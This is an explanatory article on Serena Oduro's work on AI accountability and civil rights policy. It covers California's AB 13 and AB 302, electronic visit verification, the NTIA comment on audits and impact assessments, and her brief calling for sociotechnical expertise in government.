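# Serena Oduro on AI accountability, civil rights and US federal AI policy

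## Oduro's early work and the first laws requiring impact assessments

Serena Oduro works on AI accountability in the United States: who must answer for the harm automated systems cause, and under which laws. She is policy manager at Data & Society, a research institute in New York, and leads its work on state policy. Her staff profile, *Serena Oduro*, describes her approach as sociotechnical and "rights-forward". A sociotechnical approach treats a technology and the people, institutions and practices around it as one system. For a hiring program, that system includes the recruiter who reads the scores and the applicants who are scored without ever knowing it.

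Oduro studied history at Seattle University. According to her contributor biography at Tech Policy Press, her interest in "race-conscious technology policy" came from her experience in genocide studies and technology ethics. From 2020 to 2021 she was Technology Equity Fellow at the Greenlining Institute, a California group that campaigns for economic opportunity for people of color. She then joined Data & Society as a research analyst and later became a senior policy analyst. Most of her policy writing there has several authors.

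Oduro's own voice is clearest in her work on Black feminism, a tradition of thought that starts from the experience of Black women and treats racism, sexism and class inequality as parts of one problem. In *AI Needs Black Feminism*, a talk from her time at Greenlining, she argued that this tradition supplies the theory needed to resist "algorithmic oppression". The talk presented *Do we need AI or do we need Black Feminisms?*, a "poetic guide" she wrote for the publisher Meatspace Press. The guide offers questions for developers and policymakers to ask about a proposed system, including whether an algorithm improves the well-being of Black women. Oduro also argued that models trained on past data can repeat past racism, and that existing anti-discrimination law handles the result poorly. The policy papers she wrote with others make both points in drier language.

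### California's AB 13

An automated decision system is software that makes or shapes decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a public benefit. California's Assembly Bill 13, the Automated Decision Systems Accountability Act of 2021, was meant to govern the state's own use of such software. Assemblymember Ed Chau wrote the bill and Greenlining sponsored it. Oduro's biographies credit her with "key support" for that sponsorship. Other people's names appear on Greenlining's public arguments for the bill. The factsheet lists the lawyer Vinhcent Le as its contact, and Gissela Moya, also a technology equity fellow, wrote the newspaper op-ed.

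The factsheet, the Greenlining Institute's *Assembly Bill 13 (Chau)* (2021), based its argument on failures in other states. In Arkansas, people lost home care and medical treatment under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, because of a faulty algorithm. A $47 million system in Michigan wrongly accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, and some of them went bankrupt or lost their homes. In Detroit, a market-analysis algorithm directed housing money away from the city's poorest and Blackest neighborhoods. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 13 (Chau)* (2021), the legislative staff's analysis of the bill, added that fewer than eight percent of the Michigan fraud charges were upheld on appeal. In Arkansas, the courts found that people could not effectively challenge a decision because they could not find out what information it was based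 on.

The bill's remedy was the impact assessment, a study of what a system does to people, communities or the environment, beyond whether it works as designed. AB 13 attached this to purchasing. The staff analysis cites two Berkeley professors, Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, on the reason: when an agency buys a machine-learning system, it also buys the policy choices inside it, and the vendor made those choices without public participation. Under the version of June 24, 2021, a company bidding to supply a high-risk system would describe in its assessment:

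- what the system can do, including foreseeable uses outside its purpose
- how its inputs lead to its outputs, and what nobody should infer from them
- what tests the company or a third party had run for bias and for privacy risks
- which groups protected by California civil rights law it might disadvantage, and how an agency should use it to avoid that

The agency would send the winning bidder's report to the California Department of Technology, with an explanation of how the public could see and contest the system's results. The department could then publish the report with trade secrets removed.

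The bill's impact assessment requirement was weakened as it moved through the legislature. Moya, in *Algorithmic racial and gender bias is real*, described an early version that covered every California business using automated decision systems. By late March 2021, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 13 (Chau)* (2021), the bill covered only companies seeking state contracts, which still had to submit an assessment. The Assembly passed the bill on June 1 by 52 votes to 16. Three weeks later, the bill only required agencies to "encourage" bidders to submit an assessment.

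Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce continued to oppose the bill. They argued that the voluntary assessment was mandatory in practice, because a bidder that left it out would lose to one that included it. They also said that companies would have to admit possible civil rights violations in writing, and that the definition of an automated decision system was too vague to show which software it covered. The committee's staff replied to the first complaint that the legislature could also remove that disadvantage by making the assessment compulsory for everyone. Consumer Reports had wanted the bill to go further even when the assessment was compulsory. It asked that vendors report later changes to their algorithms, that an independent body review the assessments, and that the same rules apply to software that agencies write themselves.

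AB 13 stalled in the Senate in August 2021. CalChamber, the California Chamber of Commerce's own news service, credited the business coalition with stopping it. Legislators later replaced the bill's text with language on an unrelated subject.

### Electronic Visit Verification

At Data & Society, Oduro turned to electronic visit verification, a technology that governments had already imposed across the country. Medicaid pays aides to help disabled and older people at home with daily tasks. The 21st Century Cures Act required every state to verify these visits electronically by January 2020 (Miller, Breslin and Chapman, 2021, *Impact of Electronic Visit Verficiation (EVV) on Personal Care Services Workers*). A compliant system must record the type of service, the person receiving it, the date, the place, the worker, and the visit's start and end times (MACPAC, 2019, *Electronic Visit Verification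 for Personal Care Services Status of State Implementation*). Aides check in daily through systems that use GPS tracking and biometric identity checks (Mateescu, 2024, *Working against the Clock*). Officials presented the systems as a defense against fraud, waste and abuse.

For the 2021 report *Electronic Visit Verification*, Data & Society researcher Alexandra Mateescu interviewed advocates, activists and twenty workers and care recipients. She found that the technology harmed both aides and clients. Aides, who are disproportionately women of color and immigrants, took on extra, unacknowledged work under a system built on distrust of them. Because an aide is usually beside the client, tracking the aide also tracks the client. OnLabor's *electronic visit verification surveils homecare workers and clients* explains that some apps draw a GPS boundary around the client's home and require the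 aide to be inside it when clocking in or out, so the two cannot easily meet elsewhere. In a 2020 survey, care recipients reported going out less for fear of breaking the boundary rules.

One of Oduro's early publications at the institute was *Electronic Visit Verification*, the policy brief that accompanied the report. Oduro, Smith and Mateescu (2021) described the case as part of a wider pattern in which governments buy technical fixes for structural problems and police the people who depend on public benefits. They wrote that these systems often lack transparency and any route of appeal, which leaves people with few resources to fight for services they already have a right to. They called on federal and state governments to commit to using algorithms in ways that the affected communities help to shape.

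The case also shows why Oduro and her colleagues distinguish impact assessments from technical checks. An app that logged all six items correctly would pass an accuracy test, but its users might still be afraid to leave the house. Federal policy has since moved toward using the data more heavily. Slides from the Michigan HomeCare & Hospice Association (2026) show the federal Medicaid agency encouraging Maine to investigate providers with unusually high numbers of manually entered or adjusted visits.

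### Four measures compared

By 2022, legislators elsewhere were proposing duties like those in AB 13. In *Obligations to assess*, a paper in the journal *Patterns*, Oduro, Moss and Metcalf (2022) compared four such measures for an audience of software developers: AB 13, a bill in Congress, a New York City hiring law and the European Union's draft AI Act. Emanuel Moss was then an anthropologist at Intel Labs, and Jacob Metcalf directed a research program at Data & Society.

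| Measure | Identifying harms | Public transparency | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 13 (California) | Agencies encourage bidders to submit an impact assessment | The state may publish the winning bidder's report | Bidders describe possible disparate impacts and how to limit them |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 (US Congress) | Companies assess systems used for critical decisions, such as those on jobs, housing and health care | The Federal Trade Commission publishes summaries and yearly trends | Companies test whether performance differs between protected groups |
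| Int. 1894 (New York City) | Automated hiring tools need a bias audit | Employers tell candidates that they use a tool and what it assesses | The audit looks for bias |
| AI Act (European Union, 2021 draft) | The law bans some systems and sorts the rest by risk | Developers document that they comply | Systems must not discriminate by gender, race or other traits |

The measures differ most in whom they involve. Under the bill in Congress, companies would have had to consult outsiders, including advocates for the groups a system affects, unless this was prohibitively difficult. Oduro and her co-authors valued this because it let people outside the company help decide what counts as harm, though they noted that communities would take part mostly through advocacy organizations. Critics faulted the European draft for giving little attention to the interests of affected communities.

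Most of the discrimination measures rely on disparate impact, a concept in American law that covers practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The usual numerical test is the four-fifths rule, which compares the rates at which two groups succeed. If a screening tool passes 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.70. That is below the threshold of 0.80, so the tool counts as suspect and probably needs adjustment. It would have to pass at least 40% of Black applicants to meet the threshold. A low ratio does not settle a legal case, because under federal employment law an employer can still defend a practice as job-related and necessary to the business.

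Oduro and colleagues report that the rule and its close variants have become the dominant model of discrimination in fairness research, in open-source fairness tools and inside technology companies. They think this is a mistake. The threshold has no clear empirical basis, and it appeals partly because engineers can fix a bad ratio with statistical techniques. Checking only the ratio also limits the inquiry to the software. In the example, the employer could raise the pass rate to 40% without anyone asking what the tool measures or why the company wanted it.

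Their deeper objection is that statistical methods usually treat race as a fixed attribute, when it is a social category whose meaning varies from place to place. The United States, Europe and Brazil understand race in different and perhaps incompatible ways, so a single measurement will not work for a platform that operates in all three. Treating race as a column in a table also encourages people to believe that a system cannot be racist if the column is deleted. Europe has the opposite problem, because many data rules there bar companies from collecting the demographic information needed to test for discrimination.

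This critique is stronger as a warning than as guidance because it offers no replacement for the ratio. The authors concede that existing law gives developers no guidelines for analyzing an algorithm's discriminatory effects, and they ask developers, lawyers, social scientists and affected communities to work out a replacement together. A company with a compliance deadline would probably keep using the four-fifths rule in the meantime.

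Even so, the authors were hopeful about assessment. They expected it to produce shared facts about what a system does, which regulators could use to enforce existing rules and the public could use to dispute a system's purpose. But they said measuring an "impact" makes sense only where some party is already responsible for preventing and repairing the harm.

### What became of the measures

The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 never left committee and expired when that Congress ended in January 2023. A broader privacy bill that included many of its provisions expired too. Sponsors reintroduced the act in 2023 and 2025, but Congress has not passed it.

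The final text of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses two of the complaints in the *Patterns* paper. Public bodies must assess how most high-risk systems would affect fundamental rights before using them, and developers may, under strict conditions, process sensitive personal data to detect bias. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in some cases to December 2027.

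New York's law, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, was the first real test of the idea. Researchers from Data & Society and Cornell University, including Metcalf, had student investigators look for the required disclosures from 391 employers. The students found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to applicants. Aiha Nguyen, a program director at Data & Society, said in The Hill's *Our government shouldn’t use the public sector as a guinea pig* that compliance appeared "astonishingly low" and that the law was of limited use to job seekers. But employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt.

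In 2023, Greenlining sponsored AB 302, a California bill that revived AB 13's inventory of high-risk systems in state agencies. The new bill dropped the vendors' assessments, which were the costly part of AB 13, and this removed the resistance. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 302 (Ward)* (2023) lists no known opposition and an Assembly vote of 79 to 0. Governor Newsom signed the bill that October.

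The state reported no high-risk systems in its first inventory. Yet the prison system had used COMPAS, a program that scores incarcerated people, for at least a decade, and the unemployment agency had a fraud detector that paused benefits for 600,000 people at the end of 2020, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). For the second inventory, officials met with agencies and questioned their answers. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) lists six systems in use, including COMPAS, an unemployment fraud detector and a tool that California State University uses to detect AI-written student work. Six other agencies first reported high-risk systems and then withdrew them. Each agency still makes the final decision on whether its systems are high-risk.

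The inventory does give the public something to contest. One entry covers a risk score that prison officials calculate from criminal records. People with the highest score cannot enter the state's community reentry programs, and anyone who disputes an automated score must appeal to the county that supplied the record, because the prison system cannot change it. The entries give less detail about bias. For COMPAS, the California Department of Technology lists staff training, manual overrides and a second scoring tool as safeguards, but no results by race.

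In both New York and California, the organization that uses a system also decides whether it has anything to disclose. That makes it harder to establish the shared facts that Oduro and her co-authors hoped for. California's move from zero reported systems to six suggests a fairly ordinary remedy, which is to have someone with authority check the answers.

Checking also requires a legal standard, and in the United States that standard has lost federal support. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The order cannot repeal the disparate-impact standard that Congress wrote into federal employment law in 1991, and workers can still sue under it. But the *Patterns* paper had criticized the four-fifths rule for catching too little,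 and its argument relied on regulators going further. An assessment showing a ratio of 0.70 is now mainly useful to private plaintiffs and to state and city governments.

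## The 2023 comment to the Commerce Department on AI accountability

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) is a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. In April 2023 it asked the public how to hold organizations responsible for the AI systems they build and use. Its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) contained 34 questions, including ones about what audits and assessments are for, when they should take place, who should pay for them and what role the law should play.

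NTIA received roughly 1,447 written comments, according to the Benton Institute's *NTIA Receives More Than 1,400 Comments on AI Accountability Policy* (2023). Individuals wrote about 1,250 of them. Of the organizations that commented, 48% were companies or trade associations, 37% were advocacy groups and 15% were research bodies, according to NTIA's *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024).

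Oduro wrote Data & Society's *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration’s Request for Comment* (2023) with Ranjit Singh, a researcher there, and Jacob Metcalf, her co-author on the *Patterns* paper. They asked the government to require public documentation, impact assessments and means of redress. They argued that people cannot protect themselves from systems they have no legal right to inspect or change.

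### Audits, impact assessments and certifications

NTIA had noted that "audit" and "assessment" have no standard definitions. Often, an assessment means an organization's own review of its system and an audit means a review by outsiders. Oduro and her co-authors instead defined the terms by what the reviewer examines:

- In an **audit**, the reviewer checks whether a system functions as it should according to a developer's claim, an independent standard, a contract, or ethical or scientific terms set by researchers.
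- In an **impact assessment**, the reviewer judges the system's wider effects against norms such as human rights or a community's expectations of fairness.
- In a **certification**, an independent body states that the process used to develop or deploy the system met criteria the body has published.

The definition matters to anyone drafting a law. If an audit is simply an outside review, legislators may require one and think that is enough. Under Data & Society's definitions, an outside firm that measures only accuracy has told the public nothing about the system's consequences.

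Suppose a state buys software to decide who qualifies for emergency rent assistance. The software reads applicants' earnings from payroll records and denies anyone above an income limit. The contract requires its decisions to match those of experienced caseworkers at least 95% of the time.

An auditor runs the software on 10,000 old applications, and it passes because it agrees with the caseworkers on 9,700, or 97%. The auditor also checks the 300 disagreements and finds that the software sometimes counts a paycheck twice when a worker has changed jobs, which the vendor can fix. But the payroll records are three months out of date, so a tenant who lost her job last month still appears to be earning. The caseworkers used the same records and wrongly denied the same tenants, so the audit counts those denials as correct.

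Someone doing an impact assessment would talk to tenants and legal aid lawyers and would probably hear about the outdated records quickly. They might also learn that an appeal takes 60 days when a landlord can evict in 30. Neither problem breaches the contract. The interviews would probably miss the double-counted paychecks, because that error affects few people and would not appear in a denial letter.

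A certifier would check whether the vendor had followed published rules, such as documenting its data and testing for bias before release. This would help the state screen bidders and expose a vendor that had never tested anything. But a vendor could follow every rule and still sell software that fails tenants, because the delay is in the state's records.

Oduro and her co-authors thought all three checks were useful, but that only an impact assessment could help a community decide whether a system was desirable or just. They described audits as "largely technical", which does not fit well with their own definition, since it allows researchers to audit a system against ethical terms. An audit of the rent software against a standard of "no eviction before appeal" would catch one of the problems above, but only if someone already knew to set that standard.

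### How the proposed system would work

Data & Society wanted a federal agency to oversee the process. A developer would document the impacts it expected and file the documents, or a summary, with the agency. Independent organizations that evaluate AI systems could act as intermediaries. The agency would then require consultation with the people the system might affect and make the developer address harms that a change in design or use could reduce. It would also publish parts of the documentation. In the rent example, the vendor would hear about the outdated records from tenants and might have to let them submit proof of a recent job loss.

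The duty to assess would start with a "catalyzing event", an idea borrowed from environmental law. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, a development needs an environmental assessment when it receives federal funding or crosses state lines. For AI, the comment suggested two triggers: a developer's internal evaluation of a model, and the integration of that model into a system for a particular use. The trigger has to come while the developer can still change the design. Organizations can carry out privacy impact assessments at any point before launch, and critics worry that the results come too late to matter.

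Checks would continue after launch, because early estimates of harm can be too high or too low. Developers could audit their own systems throughout development, other auditors could test them before deployment, and independent researchers could examine them afterwards. People could also challenge in court whether a developer had followed the required steps. A tenant would probably find it easier to prove that a vendor had skipped the consultation than that a secret formula had discriminated against her.

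The comment does not set penalties, exempt small companies, estimate costs or name the overseeing agency. It proposes building new rules on the existing ones in each sector, such as health care and finance, but does not explain how the overseeing agency would share power with the regulators already there.

### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The authors based their case on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document that the White House published in 2022. It has five principles:

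1. Systems should be safe and effective.
2. People should have protection from algorithmic discrimination.
3. People should have data privacy.
4. People should know when an automated system is in use and receive an explanation of its results.
5. People should have access to a human alternative, with human consideration and a fallback when the system fails.

Oduro and her co-authors argued that people can act on these rights only if developers have tested their systems for known harms before deployment and published the results. A tenant might learn from a letter that software denied her application because her income was too high, but not whether the software wrongly denies Black tenants more often or whether the vendor knew the records were out of date. If she sued, trade secret protections could prevent her from learning how the software works, and automation bias, the tendency to trust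 a computer's output, could count against her. Published test results would give her lawyer some initial evidence. She would still need a law to sue under, which the Blueprint does not supply, so Oduro and her co-authors called for binding federal rules.

### Who chooses the measures

The 2023 comment accepted that developers will always assess their own systems, but objected to developers alone choosing the metrics. The rent software's vendor, for example, could publish its 97% agreement rate and leave out the effect of the outdated records. It could also publish a lot of technical detail that helps only engineers. The comment argued that even a narrow evaluation is worth publishing, because outsiders can then dispute whether the testing was thorough enough.

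They saw a similar risk for regulators, who may come to rely entirely on the developer to define and measure harm if no one else takes part. They raised this concern after discussing Canada's assessment tool, which developers fill in themselves, and the European Union's draft AI Act. They also warned that independent auditors may soften their findings to keep a good reputation with industry, and suggested paying for audits from other sources or from pooled funds.

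Their main safeguard was to let people describe in their own words the harm they experience, because checklists and closed questionnaires miss harms that nobody anticipated. But they observe elsewhere in the comment that people often cannot tell how an algorithm led to a decision about them. Testimony would therefore miss some of the harms that a technical audit can find, like the double-counted paychecks.

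### The case against new mandates

Other commenters thought the government already had most of what it needed. Chilson and Rinehart (2023), in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, argued that markets are the main source of accountability because a company that sells bad software loses customers and its reputation. In their view, civil rights law, product liability and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices cover much of the rest. They warned that mandates could distort market signals, keep out small competitors, turn quality control into box-checking and let established companies shape the rules in their own favor.

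The market argument is weak when the person harmed is not the customer. The state buys the rent software, and a tenant cannot switch to a competitor. Chilson and Rinehart largely concede this. They list effects on third parties as a market failure that may justify intervention, and they write that government uses of AI need oversight and public participation because market feedback is missing. Their position on public benefits is therefore fairly close to that of Oduro and her co-authors. Hiring software raises a similar problem, since the employer is the customer and the rejected applicant is not.

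The Center for Data Innovation's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) also favored existing law. In it, Hodan Omaar welcomed a joint statement in which four federal agencies confirmed that civil rights laws apply to AI, and wanted other regulators to follow. Because Data & Society also wanted to build on existing rules, much of the disagreement is about evidence. A ban on discrimination helps people who can show that discrimination occurred, and mandatory public records would make that easier. Relying on existing law also means relying on agencies to enforce it, which became riskier after the 2025 order against disparate-impact liability.

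Cost is a harder problem for Data & Society's position. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce said in *NTIA AI Accountability 6 12 23* (2023) that an audit or assessment could cost up to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and predicted that some start-ups would merge or stay out of the market. The Chamber gave no source for the figure, but Oduro and her co-authors offered no estimate. Limiting the duty to high-stakes decisions would reduce the burden, and the Chamber accepted that some form of certification could be appropriate for higher-risk uses.

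The opponents' best argument is about measurement. Chilson and Rinehart cite a study in which 73 research teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces support for public services. Their answers ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. If trained researchers disagree that much, two assessors could easily reach opposite conclusions about one AI system. Data & Society asked the government to require impact assessments, but partly conceded the point by also asking it to fund research into how to conduct them.

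Omaar adds that fairness has no single definition. One housing authority might try to minimize evictions, while another might give the family at greatest risk all the help it needs, then move to the next until the money runs out. Systems built for these two goals could both work perfectly and help different families. An auditor can check that each works as intended, but somebody has to choose between them, which supports Data & Society's case for consulting the public.

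But consultation may not produce agreement. In 2018, Boston's public schools considered an algorithm that would have cut 50 of 650 buses and saved $5 million. It would also have given 54% of students in every ethnic group a start time between 8 and 9 a.m. Under the existing schedule, white students had the largest share starting in that window, at 39%. Parents protested, partly because some elementary schools would have moved from 9:30 to 7:15, and the district dropped the plan. The Center for Data Innovation concluded that officials must explain such systems and give people a chance to object. Earlier consultation might have fixed the 7:15 starts, but it might also have let the families who benefited from the old schedule block a fairer one.

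### What NTIA recommended

NTIA published its report in March 2024. Goodman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, its principal author, described accountability as a chain. Information about a system makes evaluation possible, and regulation, legal liability or the market then imposes consequences. The report made eight recommendations to the federal government:

- write guidelines for audits and auditors
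- improve standard disclosures, for example with "nutrition labels" for AI
- work out how liability rules apply to AI, and add to them if needed
- invest in staff, tools and access for evaluators
- fund research on testing
- require independent evaluation of high-risk systems where needed
- build central capacity, which could include registries of high-risk systems, incidents and audits
- require contractors and grant recipients to manage AI risks soundly

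This overlaps with the Data & Society comment's points on independent evaluation, research funding and the need for a federal privacy law. Goodman also cites the comment's criticism of voluntary documentation as "scattered, and wholly unsynchronized", and gives evidence for it. Meta broke down the training data for its first LLaMA model by source, but said only that Llama 2 used a new mix of publicly available data. OpenAI declined to describe how it had built GPT-4's dataset.

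NTIA's recommendations were more cautious than the comment. Axios' *NTIA calls for high risk AI audits* (2024) reported that NTIA wanted the government to require independent audits of high-risk AI that affects rights and safety. Goodman said such systems should face mandatory evaluation or certification "in some circumstances". Disclosures would reach the public only in some cases. None of the eight recommendations would require developers to consult the people their systems affect, though such consultation was central to Data & Society's proposal.

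NTIA's report was not binding. NTIA is not a regulator, as Chilson and Rinehart had pointed out, so other agencies or Congress would have had to act. Congress has not passed a general requirement for independent evaluation of high-risk AI. The closest binding rules came from the White House budget office, which published a draft in November 2023, before NTIA finished its report, and a final version in March 2024. Those rules applied only to federal agencies' own use of AI, and the Trump administration replaced them in 2025.

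## The 2024 brief on who should assess AI for the government

In their 2023 comment, Oduro and her co-authors warned that purely technical checks miss much of what a system does to people, but they said less about who in government could do the rest of the checking. In May 2024, Data & Society published *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, a policy brief by Oduro and Tamara Kneese, her colleague there. Oduro and Kneese (2024) argued that agencies should employ people with training in the humanities and social sciences.

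Oduro and Kneese are concerned with AI systems that work as designed but still fail in use. An engineer can test the software, but the outcome also depends on the institution using it, including its habits and who gives the orders. Anthropologists, sociologists and historians are trained to study those things. Oduro and Kneese add that they do not mean to devalue technical work.

Duke University Hospital's use of Sepsis Watch, a machine-learning program to help staff catch sepsis, shows what they mean. Sepsis is often deadly and hard to diagnose. The program's designers had modeled physicians' diagnostic skill, but nurses and technicians did most of the work of running it and interpreting its output, according to Chen and Metcalf in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a companion explainer from the institute. The program disrupted the hospital's routines and hierarchy, and it succeeded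 partly because staff found ways to repair the disruption. Testing the model's accuracy would not have revealed the disruption or the work staff did to make the program succeed.

### The brief's examples

The brief's main safety example is a pair of fatal car crashes that Raji and Dobbe (2024) had analyzed in a short workshop paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. In May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a truck in Florida because its software could not tell the truck's white side from the sky. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was crossing the road outside a crosswalk. News reports concentrated on the software errors, but the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, also examined how people had used and supervised the cars. Uber's test driver had been distracted by a phone throughout the trip. Managers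 could review drivers' behavior afterwards and warn them, but rarely did, and the board blamed an "inadequate safety culture". The Tesla driver could have taken over at any time but relied too heavily on the automation.

Oduro and Kneese write that both cars had appropriate technical safety measures and that the crashes happened because people rarely used them or hesitated. This is too generous to Tesla. Raji and Dobbe report that the board also found that Autopilot's steering-wheel check of the driver's attention was ineffective. Neither the collision warning nor the automatic brakes came on. A better attention monitor is an engineering fix, although designing one requires knowing how bored drivers behave. Accident investigators worked out the human causes, so some of the expertise that agencies need may come from safety engineering.

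A cancer project in the same paper fits the brief's argument better. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million over five years on an advice tool built with IBM's Watson. Privacy law blocked access to patient records, so the tool based its advice on medical guidelines and journal articles. The advice was often too general to help in the clinic, and by the time the project ended, no doctor had trusted the tool enough to use it on patients.

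Generative AI is harder to assess because nobody can list all of a model's possible uses in advance. Oduro and Kneese point to researchers at the University of Washington who used autoethnography, a method in which researchers study their own experience. For several months they tracked their use of generative AI, and their reflections on it, to learn how accessible it was. They found subtle prejudice against disabled people in some of the results. Researchers can use studies like this to find problems that no one had thought to test for, but the studies don't measure how common those problems are. To measure that, someone would have to turn the findings into test prompts and run them thousands of times.

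Housing audits have a longer record, and civil rights enforcement has relied on them for decades. In a typical audit, a Black tester and a white tester with similar incomes ask the same agent about the same apartment. Suppose agents offer a viewing to 90 of 100 white testers but only 70 of 100 Black testers. That gap is evidence of discrimination, even if the researchers don't know what any agent was thinking. With support from the Department of Housing and Urban Development, researchers and community organizations carried out large audits of this kind and found discrimination against Black buyers and tenants.

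Oduro and Kneese want similar methods for the algorithms that now help decide who gets an apartment. The methods would need adapting, since screening software may look up credit and court records, which an invented applicant doesn't have. The brief also recommends crowdsourced audits, which could avoid this problem because real users donate their data. But the example it cites, a 2021 contest in which Twitter paid hackers to find bias in its image-cropping software, depended on the entrants' technical skills.

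The last example came from inside an AI company. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, all at Google DeepMind, proposed evaluating AI in three layers. They used misinformation to explain them:

- **Capability:** how often does the system produce false statements?
- **Human interaction:** do people believe the false statements, given who they are and how the application presents them?
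- **Systemic impact:** does widespread use damage public knowledge or trust in the media, and are there institutions, such as fact-checkers, that can limit the damage?

The second layer can reverse the result of the first. Suppose chatbot A gives false answers 2% of the time and chatbot B 5%. A does better on a capability test. But if B shows its sources and its users catch four out of five errors, only 1% of its answers mislead anyone, compared with 2% for A if its users check nothing. Weidinger and colleagues therefore called capability tests "critical, but insufficient". The third layer is the hardest to measure, because trust in the media also changes for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

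### What agencies would do differently

The Biden administration was recruiting specialists through the National AI Talent Surge, and the White House budget office's March 2024 rules encouraged agencies to join in. In the first of the brief's three recommendations, Oduro and Kneese called for this hiring to include experts in the humanities and social sciences, with some jobs that required no technical background. An agency launching a benefits chatbot might then employ an anthropologist to watch claimants use it, or someone experienced in public consultation to ask them what they need.

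The same rules, which the Trump administration has since replaced, created work for such people by requiring agencies to document the expected benefit of an AI system with numbers, or with qualitative analysis where numbers were not feasible.

The second recommendation, on purchasing, would require vendors to show that they had done a sociotechnical evaluation, much as AB 13 would have required bidders for California contracts to describe their systems' effects. An official could reject a bid that contained only accuracy scores. However, the brief does not define an adequate evaluation. A vendor could interview six users and submit the notes, so the rule depends on the agency also hiring someone who could tell that this was too little.

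Third, people from these disciplines would help write guidelines and standards for AI, including those of the US AI Safety Institute at NIST, the federal standards agency. A guideline for testing chatbots might then call for observing real users as well as running test questions. This could have the widest effect of the three because many agencies and companies can adopt the same guideline.

### Whether the methods improve outcomes

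Oduro and Kneese write that early research has shown that "positive outcomes significantly increase" when developers use sociotechnical approaches. They cite three works. Deirdre Mulligan and Helen Nissenbaum's 2020 chapter offers a way to analyze what changes when a machine takes over a task from a person. Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* is about racism in search results, and Karen Levy's *Data Driven* is about electronic surveillance in trucking. All three help explain how technology affects people, but none compares AI projects that used sociotechnical methods with projects that did not, so they cannot show that these methods improved outcomes.

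The Sepsis Watch study supports the claim more directly, because it shows staff making a system work, but it covers one hospital program and has no comparison group. The brief's account of industry adds some indirect evidence. Xerox's research center in Palo Alto brought social scientists into product development in the late 1970s, and Intel, Microsoft and IBM employ them today. Companies would probably not have kept hiring ethnographers for more than forty years if they learned nothing useful from them. However, companies mostly study their customers, who are often not the people an algorithm harms. Oduro and Kneese also note that companies often leave social scientists in marginal ethics teams with little support.

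In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) describe how to collect better evidence. They argue that benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, capture a system's immediate output and miss the longer-term effects of using it. A benchmark can show how often an assistant answers correctly, but not whether an office does better work with it. They propose combining red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, with field testing, which shows how much those failures occur in regular use. Evaluators would also estimate what would have happened without the evaluation, a comparison missing from the works the brief cites.

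Schwartz and colleagues present a plan in their position paper but have no results yet. They also concede that machine-learning practitioners find the sociotechnical view hard to put into practice. An agency could test the brief's claim by adding social scientists to some randomly chosen AI projects and comparing the number of wrongful denials and successful appeals in projects with and without them.

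### The case for technical staff

A month after the brief came out, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argued that governments were short of technical experts. They cited figures published in 2017, according to which fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States went into government and over 65% joined companies. Governments were also writing rules they lacked the tools to enforce. For example, American and European rules required developers to report the training of very large models, but regulators could not verify whether someone was training one.

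Their example of what can go wrong is the Boeing 737. Engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration did not fully understand MCAS, the flight-control software implicated in the crashes that led regulators to ground the plane. The agency classed the software as low-risk and did not examine it more closely. A sociologist on the staff might have noticed the industry pressure and limited resources that also contributed, but probably not the danger in the software.

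Reuel and colleagues accept that good governance also needs the social sciences and public engagement, just as Oduro and Kneese accept the need for engineers. In practice, they disagree about whom agencies should hire next. The Boeing case is a good reason not to hire too many people who cannot read a technical evaluation, because an agency without that skill has to rely on the vendor's account of what its system does. It also has to rely on the vendor's account of how the system works in practice if it never talks to users. Mixed teams seem sensible, and the right mix depends on the task. For example, an agency needs engineers to check a report on a model's training, and someone who can interview tenants to find out why they do not appeal.

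### Disagreement over what "sociotechnical" means

An agency that wants to hire for sociotechnical expertise, or require it from vendors, also has to know what "sociotechnical" means. The term comes from research on British coal mining. After the Second World War, a mine owner brought in large machines that should have raised output, but unhappy workers slowed down and canceled out the gains. Researchers from the Tavistock Institute found that the miners had built their pride and social life around small, stable teams paid by the weight of coal they dug. The new machines broke up those teams. The researchers concluded that the owner had to treat the machinery and the miners' social structure as a single system.

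The term has a much looser meaning in AI policy. In an explainer that Oduro gave feedback on, Chen and Metcalf wrote that it "may be among the most misunderstood in AI policy", and that some technologists use it to dismiss social problems as someone else's job. Oduro's brief with Kneese uses a federal advisory committee's definition, studying technologies "within their social, political, economic, and cultural contexts". This definition is accurate, but it would not help a purchasing official decide whether a vendor had done enough.

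Mehrotra, De Winkel and colleagues (2025) are harsher in *The Sociotechnical Turn in AI Governance*, where they say the term has become "simultaneously ubiquitous and hollow". Their search found 1,525 articles. In a preliminary reading, they found that some authors were trying to change how developers build AI, while others were criticizing the power behind it. A third group used the word mainly to make technical products look legitimate, often by adding a checklist of social concerns at the end. Roel Dobbe, whose crash analysis the brief relies on, is a co-author. Their finding is a warning about the purchasing rule in particular, since a vague requirement encourages that kind of checklist.

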